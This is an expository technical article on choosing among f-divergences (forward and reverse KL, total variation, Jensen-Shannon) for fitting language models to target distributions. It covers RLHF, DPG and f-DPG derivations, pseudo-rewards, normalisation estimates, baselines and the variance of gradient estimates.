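# Choosing an f-divergence for aligning language models: forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon

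## Alignment as approximating a target distribution

Aligning a language model means adjusting it so that its text fits human preferences, for example so that it answers helpfully or avoids insults. One way to formalize this is to define a target distribution, which gives each text the probability it would have under an ideally behaved model. Training then moves the model's distribution towards the target. This requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual measures are f-divergences, a family whose best-known members are the forward and reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. All of them are zero when the model matches the target, but they weight mismatches differently, so they give different training signals and sometimes different final models.

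### Sampling, scoring and collapse

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The product of the successive token probabilities is the probability of the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible texts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π(x), where x is a text. Training starts from the base model, a(x).

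The standard tool for changing such a distribution is the policy gradient. The trainer samples a text from the policy, scores it with a number R(x), and shifts the model's parameters so that the text's log-probability rises if the score is good and falls if it is bad. On average the shift is proportional to

E_π[ R(x) ∇log π(x) ],

where E_π means an average over texts drawn from the policy. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, the gradient ∇log π(x) is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled text more likely, and the score sets how far to go and with which sign. In practice trainers subtract an average score first, the baseline, so that below-average texts lose probability.

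With a fixed reward, the optimum of this procedure is a policy that puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this problem distribution collapse and stress that it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. This is because giving any probability to a lower-scoring text reduces the average reward.

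A target distribution avoids the problem by fixing in advance how probability should be spread. It is usually defined by a non-negative score P(x), which is normalized to give p(x) = P(x)/Z, where the partition function Z is the sum of P over all texts. Computing P(x) for a given text only requires running the base model and a checker or reward model on it, but sampling from p is hard. A language model samples by choosing each token from next-token probabilities, and P does not directly provide these because they depend on the scores of every possible way to complete the text. Sampling from the base model and discarding the texts that fail is very wasteful when the desired property is rare. For example, GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, produces the word "amusing" in about 6 of every 100,000 texts, so a filter for that word would discard nearly 17,000 texts for each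 one it kept. Researchers are therefore interested in training a policy that approximates p and is easy to sample from.

### Three kinds of target

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes binary, scalar and distributional preferences. Each kind has its own formula for the target distribution, and each formula starts from the base model. The output gets its fluency and variety from the base model, since a reward for politeness, for example, contains no information about grammar.

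A **binary target** suits a rule that a text either meets or breaks. Let b(x) = 1 if x contains no curse word and b(x) = 0 if it does. The target is

p(x) ∝ a(x) b(x),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose that the base model could write only four texts, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that only the first contains a curse. Then Z = 0.6, and the target gives the other three texts probabilities of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, still in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. The same formula works for mathematics. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, let b(x) be the verdict of an automatic proof checker, so that the target drops wrong proofs and keeps the right ones in the base model's proportions. Z is then simply the share of the base model's answers that pass.

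No other distribution that obeys the rule is closer to the base model, if closeness means KL(c‖a), the average of log(c(x)/a(x)) over texts drawn from c. On permitted texts a(x) = Z p(x), so any distribution c that keeps to them satisfies

KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + log(1/Z).

The last term is the same for every c, and KL(c‖p) is zero only if c = p.

A **scalar target** suits qualities that come in degrees, such as helpfulness. A reward model, which has learned from human judgements, gives each text a number r(x), and

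p(x) ∝ a(x) exp(r(x)/β).

The smaller the constant β, the more the reward counts. An extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This target maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, so no distribution with the same average reward has a smaller KL divergence from the base model. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the scalar target approaches the binary one as β approaches zero, as Kruszewski and colleagues prove.

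A **distributional target** is for preferences about the output as a whole. One may want half of a model's biographies to be about women, but a single biography cannot meet or break that condition. The target is

p(x) ∝ a(x) exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)),

where each φᵢ is a measurable feature of a text and the coefficients λᵢ take whatever values make the features' averages under p come out right. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, tried this on a version of GPT-2 that had learned from Wikipedia biographies and wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. To reach 50%, the weight of every biography of a woman must grow by a factor of 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, which makes λ about 2.5. When there are several features the arithmetic is less simple. Khalifa and colleagues then draw a batch of texts from the base model, weight each by exp(Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)),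 and adjust the coefficients until the weighted averages match the desired ones.

A theorem of information geometry gives KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a) for every distribution c with the required averages, so p is again the closest of these to a. The scalar target has the same exponential form, with the reward as its only feature and 1/β as the coefficient. However, the engineer picks β by hand, whereas the desired average determines λ.

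### RLHF as reverse KL, GDC as forward KL

Most people who train towards the scalar target never write it down. They use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became famous with ChatGPT, and maximise the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model:

E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖a).

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved that this is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the scalar target. One only has to insert the formula for p into the definition:

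KL(π‖p) = E_π[ log π(x) − log p(x) ]

= E_π[ log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β ] + log Z

= log Z − (1/β) ( E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π‖a) ).

Since log Z does not depend on the policy, raising the RLHF objective lowers KL(π‖p), and vice versa. This result is now standard. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof "for completeness" and traces it to older work that treats control as statistical inference.

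The last line contains two KL divergences. The penalty KL(π‖a) measures how far the policy has moved from the base model and helps determine the target, while KL(π‖p) measures how far the policy still is from that target. The equivalence holds only with the penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include it, but many people who train reasoning models turn it off. With β = 0, the scalar target no longer exists and the objective becomes plain reward maximisation, with collapse as its optimum.

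A separate line of work began with an explicit target. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) wanted to fit a policy to a distribution that they could score but not, in general, sample. Their method, Distributional Policy Gradient (DPG), replaces the reward R(x) in the ordinary policy gradient with P(x)/π(x), the target's score for a text divided by the policy's probability of producing it. This ratio falls as the policy produces the text more often, so training does not keep favouring a single text. The substitution minimises KL(p‖π), the forward KL. They tested DPG on strings of 30 binary digits that had to contain a certain pattern, a toy problem in which they could sample from the target. DPG came within about 2% of the test loss (cross-entropy) achieved by supervised training on those samples, but only when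 it drew its own samples from a fixed model, which they replaced whenever the policy had become better than it. Training had trouble converging when they sampled from the constantly changing policy itself.

Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and called it Generation with Distributional Control (GDC). One of their comparisons shows how matching a target distribution differs from maximising its score, P(x). A policy trained to maximise P(x) for "very positive" text wrote "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. The sentences they print from GDC, which used the same P(x), each occurred once. However, GDC did not reach its targets. The share of women in its generated biographies rose from 7.4% to about 36%, well short of the 50% target. Because the target distribution p is explicit, we can tell that the policy fell short because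 it had not matched p, which did have the right average.

### The f-divergences

As of 2022, RLHF minimised reverse KL to an implicit target, while GDC minimised forward KL to an explicit one, so comparing them meant changing both the target and the divergence. Go and colleagues separated the two choices with f-DPG, a policy-gradient method that can minimise any f-divergence to any target that can be scored. It reduces to the original DPG under forward KL, and to RLHF under reverse KL to the scalar target.

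An f-divergence starts from a generator, a convex function f on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0. The divergence is the average of f, over texts drawn from the target, at the ratio of policy to target probability:

D_f(π‖p) = E_p[ f(π(x)/p(x)) ].

Under the target the ratio averages at most 1, and exactly 1 if the policy produces nothing that the target excludes. In that case convexity guarantees that the divergence is never negative. If the policy does give probability to texts with p(x) = 0, the definition has an extra term, which is that probability times f′(∞), the slope that f approaches for very large ratios. The four members that matter most are these, with t = π(x)/p(x) and m for the equal mixture of π and p:

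| Divergence | Definition | Generator f(t) | f′(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | KL(p‖π) = E_p[log(p/π)] | −log t | 0 |
| Reverse KL | KL(π‖p) = E_π[log(π/p)] | t log t | ∞ |
| Total variation | half the summed absolute difference between π and p | ½ abs(t − 1) | ½ |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ KL(π‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m) | ½ [t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1))] | ½ log 2 |

Go and colleagues leave out the factor ½ in the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which doubles its values but doesn't move its minimum. The infinite entry for reverse KL matters in practice because a neural language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, including texts that a binary target forbids, so its reverse KL to a binary target is always infinite. RLHF avoids this because its scalar target makes bad texts improbable without excluding them.

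Throughout, forward KL means KL(p‖π) and reverse KL means KL(π‖p), where p is the target and π the policy. Papers use these names differently, depending on which two distributions they compare. Khalifa and colleagues call KL(p‖a) the forward KL and KL(π‖a) the reverse KL, although the base model a is the second argument in both. Lambert uses "reverse KL to the reference policy" for the RLHF penalty, which is a divergence from the base model and not from the target. The generator f also depends on the order of the arguments. The forward KL is D_f(π‖p) with f(t) = −log t, but it is also D_f(p‖π) with f(t) = t log t. In general, swapping the two arguments leaves the divergence unchanged if f(t) is replaced with t f(1/t).

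All four divergences are zero when π = p and positive otherwise, so the choice among them would not affect the result if training always reached p. The choice matters during training because samples and time are limited, and the divergences differ in how large and how noisy a correction each sample produces. It also matters if no setting of the model's parameters reproduces p, since the closest achievable model may then depend on the divergence.

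## How an f-divergence becomes a reward for each sample

Gradient descent on D_f(π‖p) requires the gradient of the divergence with respect to the policy's parameters. By definition the divergence is an average over texts drawn from the target, and nobody can sample from the target. Go and colleagues get around this with a theorem that turns the gradient into an average over the policy's own texts:

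∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′(π(x)/p(x)) ∇log π(x) ].

Apart from its sign, the right-hand side is an ordinary policy gradient with f′, the derivative of the generator, in place of the reward. A trainer can therefore minimise any f-divergence with the usual reinforcement learning loop.

### Proof of the theorem

Suppose that texts have a maximum length, so that there are finitely many of them and a sum over texts can be differentiated term by term. The divergence has one part for texts that the target allows and one for texts that it excludes:

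D_f(π‖p) = Σ p(x) f(π(x)/p(x)) [over texts with p(x) > 0] + f′(∞) Σ π(x) [over texts with p(x) = 0].

By the chain rule, the gradient of p f(π/p) is p · f′(π/p) · (∇π)/p, which simplifies to f′(π/p) ∇π. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals π f′(π/p) ∇log π. Summing over all texts therefore gives the average of f′(π/p) ∇log π over texts drawn from the policy π rather than the target p.

An excluded text contributes f′(∞) ∇π = π f′(∞) ∇log π. This has the same form as the term for other texts if we define f′(π/p) as f′(∞) wherever p(x) = 0. Adding the two parts gives the theorem. Go and colleagues note that an earlier, similar result for variational inference did not cover excluded texts. Aligning language models requires this case whenever the target is binary.

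The theorem also assumes either that every policy in the family gives positive probability to every text the target allows, or that the set of texts with positive probability is the same for all parameter settings. Otherwise, a small change of parameters could move a text into or out of the set where p(x) > 0 and π(x) = 0, and the divergence might jump and have no gradient. Each text in that set contributes p(x) f(0) to the divergence, which is infinite for forward KL. A standard language model meets both conditions because its softmax output layer gives every token a positive probability. The samples must then come from the full softmax, because common shortcuts such as top-k sampling, which discards all but the k most likely tokens, draw from a different distribution.

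The factor f′(π(x)/p(x)) is the rate at which the divergence grows as π(x) grows. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to control the probabilities of categories of output instead of single texts, for example the share of solutions that a model writes in Hindi. The reward for a category is minus the derivative of the divergence with respect to the category's probability, which gives the same formulas as the reward for a text.

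### Four pseudo-rewards

Training has to reduce the divergence, so it moves against the gradient. This fixes the sign of the pseudo-reward:

R(x) = −f′(π(x)/p(x)), with the update θ ← θ + α R(x) ∇log π(x),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and α is the learning rate. Readers who consult Go and colleagues should know that their theorem is correct but that the minus sign is missing from the update line of their printed algorithm and from an equation in their passage on baselines. Forward KL makes the slip easy to see. Its f′ is always negative where the target is positive, so the printed update would lower the probability of every permitted text, most strongly for the texts that the policy underproduces. Kruszewski and colleagues print the rule with the correct sign.

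With the generators given earlier, each pseudo-reward takes one line, where t = π/p:

- Forward KL has f′(t) = −1/t, so R = p/π. This is the original DPG rule.
- Reverse KL has f′(t) = log t + 1, so R = log(p/π) − 1, or log(p/π) without the constant.
- Total variation has f′(t) = ½ above t = 1 and −½ below it, so R = +½ if the policy underproduces the text and −½ if it overproduces it. The derivative does not exist at t = 1, but exact ties are so rare that the value chosen there hardly matters.
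- Jensen-Shannon has f′(t) = ½ log(2t/(t + 1)), so R = ½ [log(1 + p/π) − log 2]. The numbers below omit the factor ½, which only rescales the learning rate.

Go and colleagues call the resulting methods KL-DPG, RKL-DPG, TV-DPG and JS-DPG. A text with zero probability under the target receives a reward of −f′(∞), which is 0 for forward KL, −½ for total variation, −log 2 for Jensen-Shannon and minus infinity for reverse KL. One of Kulkarni and colleagues' targets gave two categories zero probability. They replaced the zeros with a small positive number so that they could use reverse KL.

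The generator f is not unique. Adding c(t − 1) to it leaves the divergence unchanged but shifts every pseudo-reward by −c, so constants can be dropped and formulas differ between papers. For forward KL, Kruszewski and colleagues use −log t + t − 1 rather than −log t, which changes the pseudo-reward from p/π to p/π − 1 and f′(∞) from 0 to 1. An excluded text then receives −1 instead of 0, and an average text receives 0 instead of 1, so the excluded text is one unit below average in both versions. Some papers also swap the divergence's arguments. For D_f(p‖π), Zhang and Ba (2026) show in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the pseudo-reward is w f′(w) − f(w), with w = p/π.

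A pseudo-reward differs from a normal reward because it depends on the policy, and changes whenever the policy does. In general, the gradient of an average reward of this kind has two parts, E_π[R ∇log π] and E_π[∇R], and f-DPG uses only the first. Korbak and colleagues, in the paper that proved the RLHF equivalence, therefore warn against reading DPG as reward maximisation. The average of p/π under the policy is

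Σ π(x) · p(x)/π(x) = Σ p(x) = 1

whatever the policy is, so there is nothing to maximise, and the two parts of the gradient cancel. Reverse KL is a special case in which E_π[∇R] is zero. Its average pseudo-reward, log(p/π), is −KL(π‖p), and raising that average is the same as lowering the divergence.

### The algorithm step by step

f-DPG starts with the policy equal to the base model and repeats five steps:

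1. Sample a text x from the policy.
2. Compute its target score P(x) and its probability π(x), and add P(x)/π(x) to a running average, which serves as the estimate of Z.
3. Divide P(x)/π(x) by this estimate to get the density ratio p(x)/π(x).
4. Convert the ratio into the pseudo-reward R(x) and subtract a baseline B.
5. Update the parameters by α (R(x) − B) ∇log π(x).

**Estimating Z.** The second step is importance sampling, a way to compute a sum over one distribution with samples from another. It works because

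E_π[ P(x)/π(x) ] = Σ π(x) · P(x)/π(x) = Σ P(x) = Z.

The identity holds for every policy that can produce all the texts the target allows. Samples from earlier stages of training can therefore still be used, and the estimate improves as they accumulate. Go and colleagues tested the estimate on a scalar target that rewarded the word "amazing", where the true Z can be calculated from how often the base model writes the word. The estimate converged to the true value for all four divergences, and the trained models did not differ significantly from models trained with the exact Z.

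Total variation and Jensen-Shannon require an estimate of Z, but forward and reverse KL do not. In forward KL, Z scales every reward by the same factor, which the learning rate can absorb, so the policy updates in the GDC method of Khalifa and colleagues did not need it. In reverse KL, Z adds the same constant, −log Z, to every reward, and the baseline removes it, which is why RLHF can ignore Z. Neither the learning rate nor the baseline can correct for Z in the other two divergences. For example, an estimate of Z that is double the true value halves every ratio, so under total variation each text with a true ratio between 1 and 2 receives a penalty instead of a reward.

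**Subtracting a baseline.** A constant B leaves the expected gradient unchanged because

E_π[∇log π(x)] = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards can greatly reduce the noise in the gradient. Without one, if all rewards in a batch are near −10, the update pushes down the probability of every sampled text, and only the slight differences between these pushes are informative. The usual baseline is the average reward. For forward KL this average is exactly 1, so it doesn't need to be estimated. For the other three divergences, Go and colleagues use a moving average in which each new value has a weight of 1%. They found that baselines helped all four methods, and RKL-DPG the most, probably because its rewards include large negative numbers.

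Korbak and colleagues had already measured the benefit of a baseline for forward KL, again with the word "amazing" as the constraint. With a baseline and batches of 256 texts, half of the policy's outputs contained the word after a million samples. Without a baseline, the share never reached half at that batch size. The baseline also made large batches less necessary, since training with 2,048 texts per batch needed four million samples to get equally far.

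When the baseline is the average reward of a small batch, it should exclude the reward of the text being scored. Otherwise the baseline depends on that text, and the proof above no longer applies. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore use a leave-one-out baseline, the average reward of the other samples. Including the text's own reward would cause only a mild bias. Zhang and Ba's calculation implies that it multiplies the expected gradient by (N − 1)/N for a batch of N, so with four samples the expected gradient is a quarter smaller but has the same direction.

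In the last step, we must treat R(x) as a constant, even though it contains π(x). Zhang and Ba's proof of the theorem shows why. They write the divergence as an average over the policy's texts, D_f(π‖p) = E_π[g(w)], with w = p/π and g(w) = w f(1/w). Changing the parameters changes both which texts the policy samples, which contributes g(w) ∇log π, and the value of g for each text, which contributes −w g′(w) ∇log π. These two terms add up to f′(1/w) ∇log π, as in the theorem.

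A programmer who averages g over a batch and lets the software differentiate the result gets only the second contribution. For reverse KL, where g(w) = −log w, this contribution is ∇log π, whose average is zero, so the update is only noise. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, report this kind of error in open-source code for the RLHF penalty, KL(π‖a). In their small simulation, the mistaken update made the divergence rise. Another popular estimate, log(π/a) + a/π − 1, has the correct average value and less noise, but differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(a‖π) instead of KL(π‖a). The remedy is to block differentiation through R(x), which is called stop-gradient, and differentiate only log π(x).

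The pseudo-reward also applies to the whole text. Because log π(x) is a sum over tokens, each token's gradient is multiplied by the same pseudo-reward. The penalty part of the RLHF reward, log(π/a), is itself a sum over tokens. Tang and Munos show that giving each token only its own term loses part of the gradient, since an early token influences which tokens follow and hence the later terms. Each token needs its own term plus all later ones. The earlier terms can be dropped because their contribution to that token's gradient averages to zero.

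The samples can also come from a distribution q other than the current policy π. Multiplying each update by π(x)/q(x) corrects for the difference. For forward KL, this turns p/π − 1 into p/q − π/q, which Korbak and colleagues use when they sample from a fixed earlier copy of the policy.

### One target for each prompt

So far the policy has generated text without a prompt. A model that translates, summarises or writes proofs receives a prompt c, and the right answers depend on c, so each prompt has its own target, p_c(x) = P_c(x)/Z_c. The training objective becomes the average of D_f(π(·|c)‖p_c) over prompts, and its gradient is the average of the gradients that the theorem gives for each prompt.

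*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extended DPG to prompts, where Z is harder to avoid because each prompt c has its own value, Z_c. With a binary target, Z_c is the share of the base model's answers that pass, which may be 60% for one prompt and 0.1% for another. If the algorithm uses a single constant Z for every prompt, the gradient for prompt c is Z_c/Z times as large as it should be, and the prompts that the base model handles worst count least. The learning rate cannot correct this because it is the same for every prompt. The paper's algorithm therefore draws M answers to each prompt and estimates Z_c from those alone, adding a small constant to the estimate to avoid dividing by zero.

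One test used T5, a Google language model, which had to write numbers as digits when translating from English to French. The base model did so in 0.6% of cases. Training with a separate Z_c for each prompt raised this to about 70%, and the policy came much closer to its targets than one trained with a single shared constant. Reverse KL does not need Z_c as long as each prompt has its own baseline, because subtracting the baseline removes log Z_c.

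An estimate from a few answers is crude. It is also biased when the same answers supply the estimate and receive the rewards, because the estimated ratio p/π cannot exceed the number of samples, M, even when the true ratio is larger. For forward KL with a scalar target, Zhang and Ba show that the estimated ratios divided by M form a softmax. They are positive and sum to one, so the total reward across a prompt's samples is fixed. Kulkarni and colleagues' estimates have a related bias because they calculate each category's probability from its count in a group of 16 or 32 outputs, and the KL and Jensen-Shannon rewards are nonlinear functions of that noisy count.

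In practice, a rough estimate of Z_c may be enough. When training a theorem prover, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated Z_c from only four sampled proofs per problem. Computing it in advance from 128 proofs by the base model gave no clear advantage. They set a minimum of 0.0001 for the estimate, which would otherwise be zero when all four proofs fail. In that case, all four receive the same reward, the leave-one-out baseline cancels it, and the problem contributes nothing to that update.

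### How the rewards differ

All four pseudo-rewards are non-decreasing in p/π, and they differ most at the extremes. Each cell in the table below gives the limit of the reward, then, after the semicolon, the limit of the reward times π(x). The second limit measures the expected push on a text, because a text that the policy seldom produces seldom receives its reward. In the p/π → 0 column, the target probability p shrinks while π stays fixed, and in the p/π → ∞ column, the policy's probability π shrinks while p stays fixed.

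| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | p/π → 0 | p/π → 1 | p/π → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −1; −π | 0; 0 | +∞; p |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | −∞; −∞ | 0; 0 | +∞; 0 |
| Total variation | +½ or −½ | −½; −½π | jumps from −½ to +½; from −½π to +½π | +½; 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | −log 2; −π log 2 | 0; 0 | +∞; 0 |

Of the four divergences, only reverse KL has an unlimited penalty for texts that the target makes improbable, and only forward KL keeps a non-vanishing expected push on a text that the policy has almost stopped producing. If a text has a target probability of 0.45 and its policy probability has fallen to one in a million, its expected push is 0.45 under forward KL, about 0.000013 under reverse KL, 0.000012 under Jensen-Shannon and 0.0000005 under total variation. But the forward KL figure is an average, produced by a reward of 450,000 that occurs once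 in a million samples. As Kulkarni and colleagues point out for their categories, an update based on the policy's own samples cannot directly reward what the policy did not sample.

An example with four texts shows how large these differences can be. Let the target be p = (0.45, 0.45, 0.09, 0.01) and the policy π = (0.60, 0.01, 0.08, 0.31). The policy almost never produces text 2, which should make up nearly half of its output, and it produces text 4 about thirty times as often as it should.

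| Text | p | π | p/π | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 45 | +44.00 | +3.81 | +0.50 | +3.14 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.125 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.50 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.032 | −0.97 | −3.43 | −0.50 | −0.66 |
| Mean under π | | | 1 | 0 | −1.19 | −0.41 | −0.25 |
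| Standard deviation under π | | | | 4.44 | 1.56 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Text 2 makes up 1% of the samples but accounts for 98% of the forward KL variance. A batch of 64 texts has a 53% chance of not containing it.

To see where training would go, suppose that the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, per text and turns the four logits into probabilities with a softmax. The expected update to a text's logit is then proportional to π(x) times the difference between the text's reward and the mean reward:

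| Text | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.15 | +0.54 | −0.05 | +0.07 |
| 2 | +0.44 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| 3 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.70 | −0.03 | −0.13 |

Under forward KL, the update is exactly p − π, the gap that training has to close. Under reverse KL, the update mainly lowers the probability of text 4. It also raises the logit of text 1, which the policy already overproduces, because text 4 lowers the average reward and leaves text 1 far above it. The logit of text 2 rises too, but by so much less that the probability of text 2 falls slightly at first.

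The methods' noise can be compared by the batch size at which the noise in the average gradient is as large as the gradient itself. Standard deviations alone are not enough for this comparison, because doubling all rewards doubles them, yet halving the learning rate then leaves the updates unchanged. In this example the batch size is about 91 texts for forward KL, 10 for total variation, 9 for Jensen-Shannon and between 1 and 2 for reverse KL. Total variation has the smallest standard deviation, but its expected updates are also small, so its relative noise is not the lowest. Forward KL has an accurate direction but needs many more samples to estimate it. Reverse KL gives a clear signal that initially neglects text 2.

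## Forward and reverse KL: coverage and collapse

Forward KL averages log(p/π) over texts drawn from the target p, so it includes target texts that the policy π never produces. Reverse KL averages log(π/p) over texts drawn from the policy, so it omits those texts but includes errors (texts that the target excludes), which forward KL omits. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mass-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a region in which the target concentrates its probability.

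### What omissions and errors cost

Suppose a policy never makes an error but produces only a share s of what the target allows, in the right proportions. If a text has probability p under the target, the policy gives it probability p/s when it keeps it and zero when it omits it. The reverse KL is therefore log(1/s), and the forward KL is infinite. A second policy omits nothing and keeps the right proportions, but a share 1 − s of its output consists of errors. It gives each permitted text probability s·p, so its forward KL is log(1/s) and its reverse KL is infinite. Omitting half of the target thus gives a reverse KL of 0.69, the same value that forward KL takes when half of the output consists of errors.

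A neural policy gives every text some probability, so its forward KL is finite, but it keeps growing as the policy gives less probability to texts the target includes. Suppose that half of the target's probability belongs to one group of texts, and that the policy makes no errors and otherwise keeps the target's proportions. If that group makes up 1% of the policy's output, the forward KL is 1.6 and the reverse KL is 0.64. If it makes up only one millionth, the forward KL rises to 6.2, while the reverse KL rises only to 0.69.

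Under reverse KL, the penalty for partial collapse is much smaller than the penalty for total collapse. A text the policy omits contributes nothing to the average, but the remaining texts take over its probability, which adds a penalty of log(1/s), where s is the total target probability of the texts the policy keeps. This penalty is small if the policy keeps half of the target, and about 21 if it keeps a single text with a target probability of one in a billion. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on aligning diffusion models, therefore goes too far in concluding that a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty" under reverse KL.

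The same paper uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that if the forward KL is at most δ, no text's probability differs from its target by more than √(δ/2). The same bound holds for reverse KL, so it doesn't distinguish the two. The bound is also weak, since a divergence of 0.02 still allows an error of 0.1, far more than the probability of almost any single text. Forward KL differs from reverse KL in its sensitivity to the ratio p/π, which can be huge even when both probabilities are tiny.

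Coverage has a price in accuracy. For a target with excluded texts, Kruszewski and colleagues split the divergence into an error term and a shape term. For forward KL the split is

KL(p‖π) = log(1/π(A)) + KL(p‖π_A),

where A is the set of permitted texts, π(A) is the share of the policy's output that falls in it, and π_A is that output after discarding the errors. They give an example with three possible answers, of which the second is wrong, and a target of (0.5, 0, 0.5). The policy (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) has a forward KL of 0.42, and the policy (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has one of 0.57. Forward KL thus ranks the first policy higher although it is wrong more than three times as often, because it treats the two correct answers equally.

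### The variance of the forward KL reward

The forward KL pseudo-reward p/π has an average of 1 under the policy. Its variance is therefore

Var_π(p/π) = Σ π(x) (p(x)/π(x) − 1)² = Σ p(x)²/π(x) − 1.

Statisticians call this quantity the chi-square divergence of p from π. It is itself an f-divergence, with generator 1/t − 1, and it equals the average of p/π over texts drawn from the target, minus 1. Since forward KL is the average of log(p/π) over the same texts, Jensen's inequality gives

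Var_π(p/π) ≥ exp(KL(p‖π)) − 1.

The variance thus grows at least exponentially with the divergence that training is supposed to reduce. Long texts make this worse because the KL of a text is the sum of the KLs of its tokens. If the KL averages 0.01 per token, the variance is at least 0.5 for texts of 40 tokens, the maximum length in most of the experiments by Go and colleagues, and at least 28,000 for texts of 1,024 tokens, the limit that Kruszewski and colleagues set for proofs.

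For a binary target at the start of training, the inequality is an equality. The policy is still the base model, so p/π is 1/Z for every text that passes and 0 for every text that fails, and the variance is 1/Z − 1. Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use four words of different rarity. The table uses the words' frequencies and the batch size of 258 that they list.

| Required word | Frequency in GPT-2's texts | Reward for a hit | Standard deviation | Chance of a hit in a batch |
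|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 23% |
| "restaurant" | 6 in 10,000 | 1,667 | 41 | 14% |
| "amusing" | 6 in 100,000 | 16,667 | 129 | 1.5% |
| "Wikileaks" | 8 in 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 354 | 0.2% |

These frequencies are rough. Khalifa and colleagues report a frequency of 8 in 100,000 for "Wikileaks", which would reduce the reward for a hit to 12,500.

A text without the word has p = 0, so only the baseline lowers its probability under the policy, by changing its reward from 0 to −1. This penalty is the same for gibberish as for a fluent text that merely lacks the word, and it does not grow if the policy produces the text too often. At the start of training, texts without the word contribute only a fraction Z of the expected gradient, or one thousandth for "amazing".

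The average size of the rewards does not indicate how large this variance is. Korbak and colleagues point out that the average absolute value of p/π − 1 is twice the total variation distance, so it never exceeds 2. For "Wikileaks" it is just under 2, while the standard deviation is 354.

Forward KL's large rewards are not in themselves a disadvantage. At the first update, every f-divergence with finite rewards gives one reward to every hit and another to every miss, so the expected gradients have the same direction. With the average reward as baseline, the relative noise is also the same. Forward KL becomes noisier than the others only later, when the policy has learned some kinds of hit but not others.

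Suppose that half of the base model's texts with "amazing" are film reviews and half are hotel reviews. After some training, the policy writes such film reviews 40% of the time, but hotel reviews with the word still make up only 0.05% of its output, as in the base model. The target for each is 50%, so p/π is 1.25 for the film reviews and 1,000 for the hotel reviews. The standard deviation is still 22, and the hotel reviews account for 99.9% of the variance. About one in eight batches of 258 texts contains such a hotel review. Its reward is 999 after subtracting the baseline, while the rewards of all the other texts in the batch have a combined absolute value of about 180. The update then mostly makes this text more likely, including features that have nothing to do with hotels. The same reward also preserves coverage, because without it the policy would hardly move towards the hotel reviews.

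### Reducing the variance

**Larger batches.** The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many texts. Larger batches take more computing time but don't reduce coverage, because the expected gradient stays the same. But a neglected text can be rewarded only if it appears in the batch. To include one such text on average, a batch would need 1,000 texts for "amazing" and 125,000 for "Wikileaks". Go and colleagues found that batches of 2,048 reduced the variance for "amazing", but KL-DPG still did worse than the other methods.

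The trainer can also clip the rewards. Kruszewski and colleagues cap p/π − 1 at 10, which reduces the standard deviation in the film and hotel example from 22 to 0.7. But it also reduces the expected push on the hotel reviews, measured as in the earlier example with four texts, from 0.5 to 0.005. Clipping protects the signal from all the other texts, but it doesn't make the neglected texts easier to learn, because it shrinks their signal along with their noise.

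Clipping at a limit M replaces forward KL with another f-divergence. Its generator matches that of forward KL for t above 1/(M + 1), but below that point it is a straight line that reaches f(0) = log(M + 1) instead of infinity. The minimum is still at π = p. With M = 10, however, a policy that omits half of the target's probability mass has a divergence of only 1.35, and once the policy's probability for an output is below 1/11 of the target's, lowering it further adds very little.

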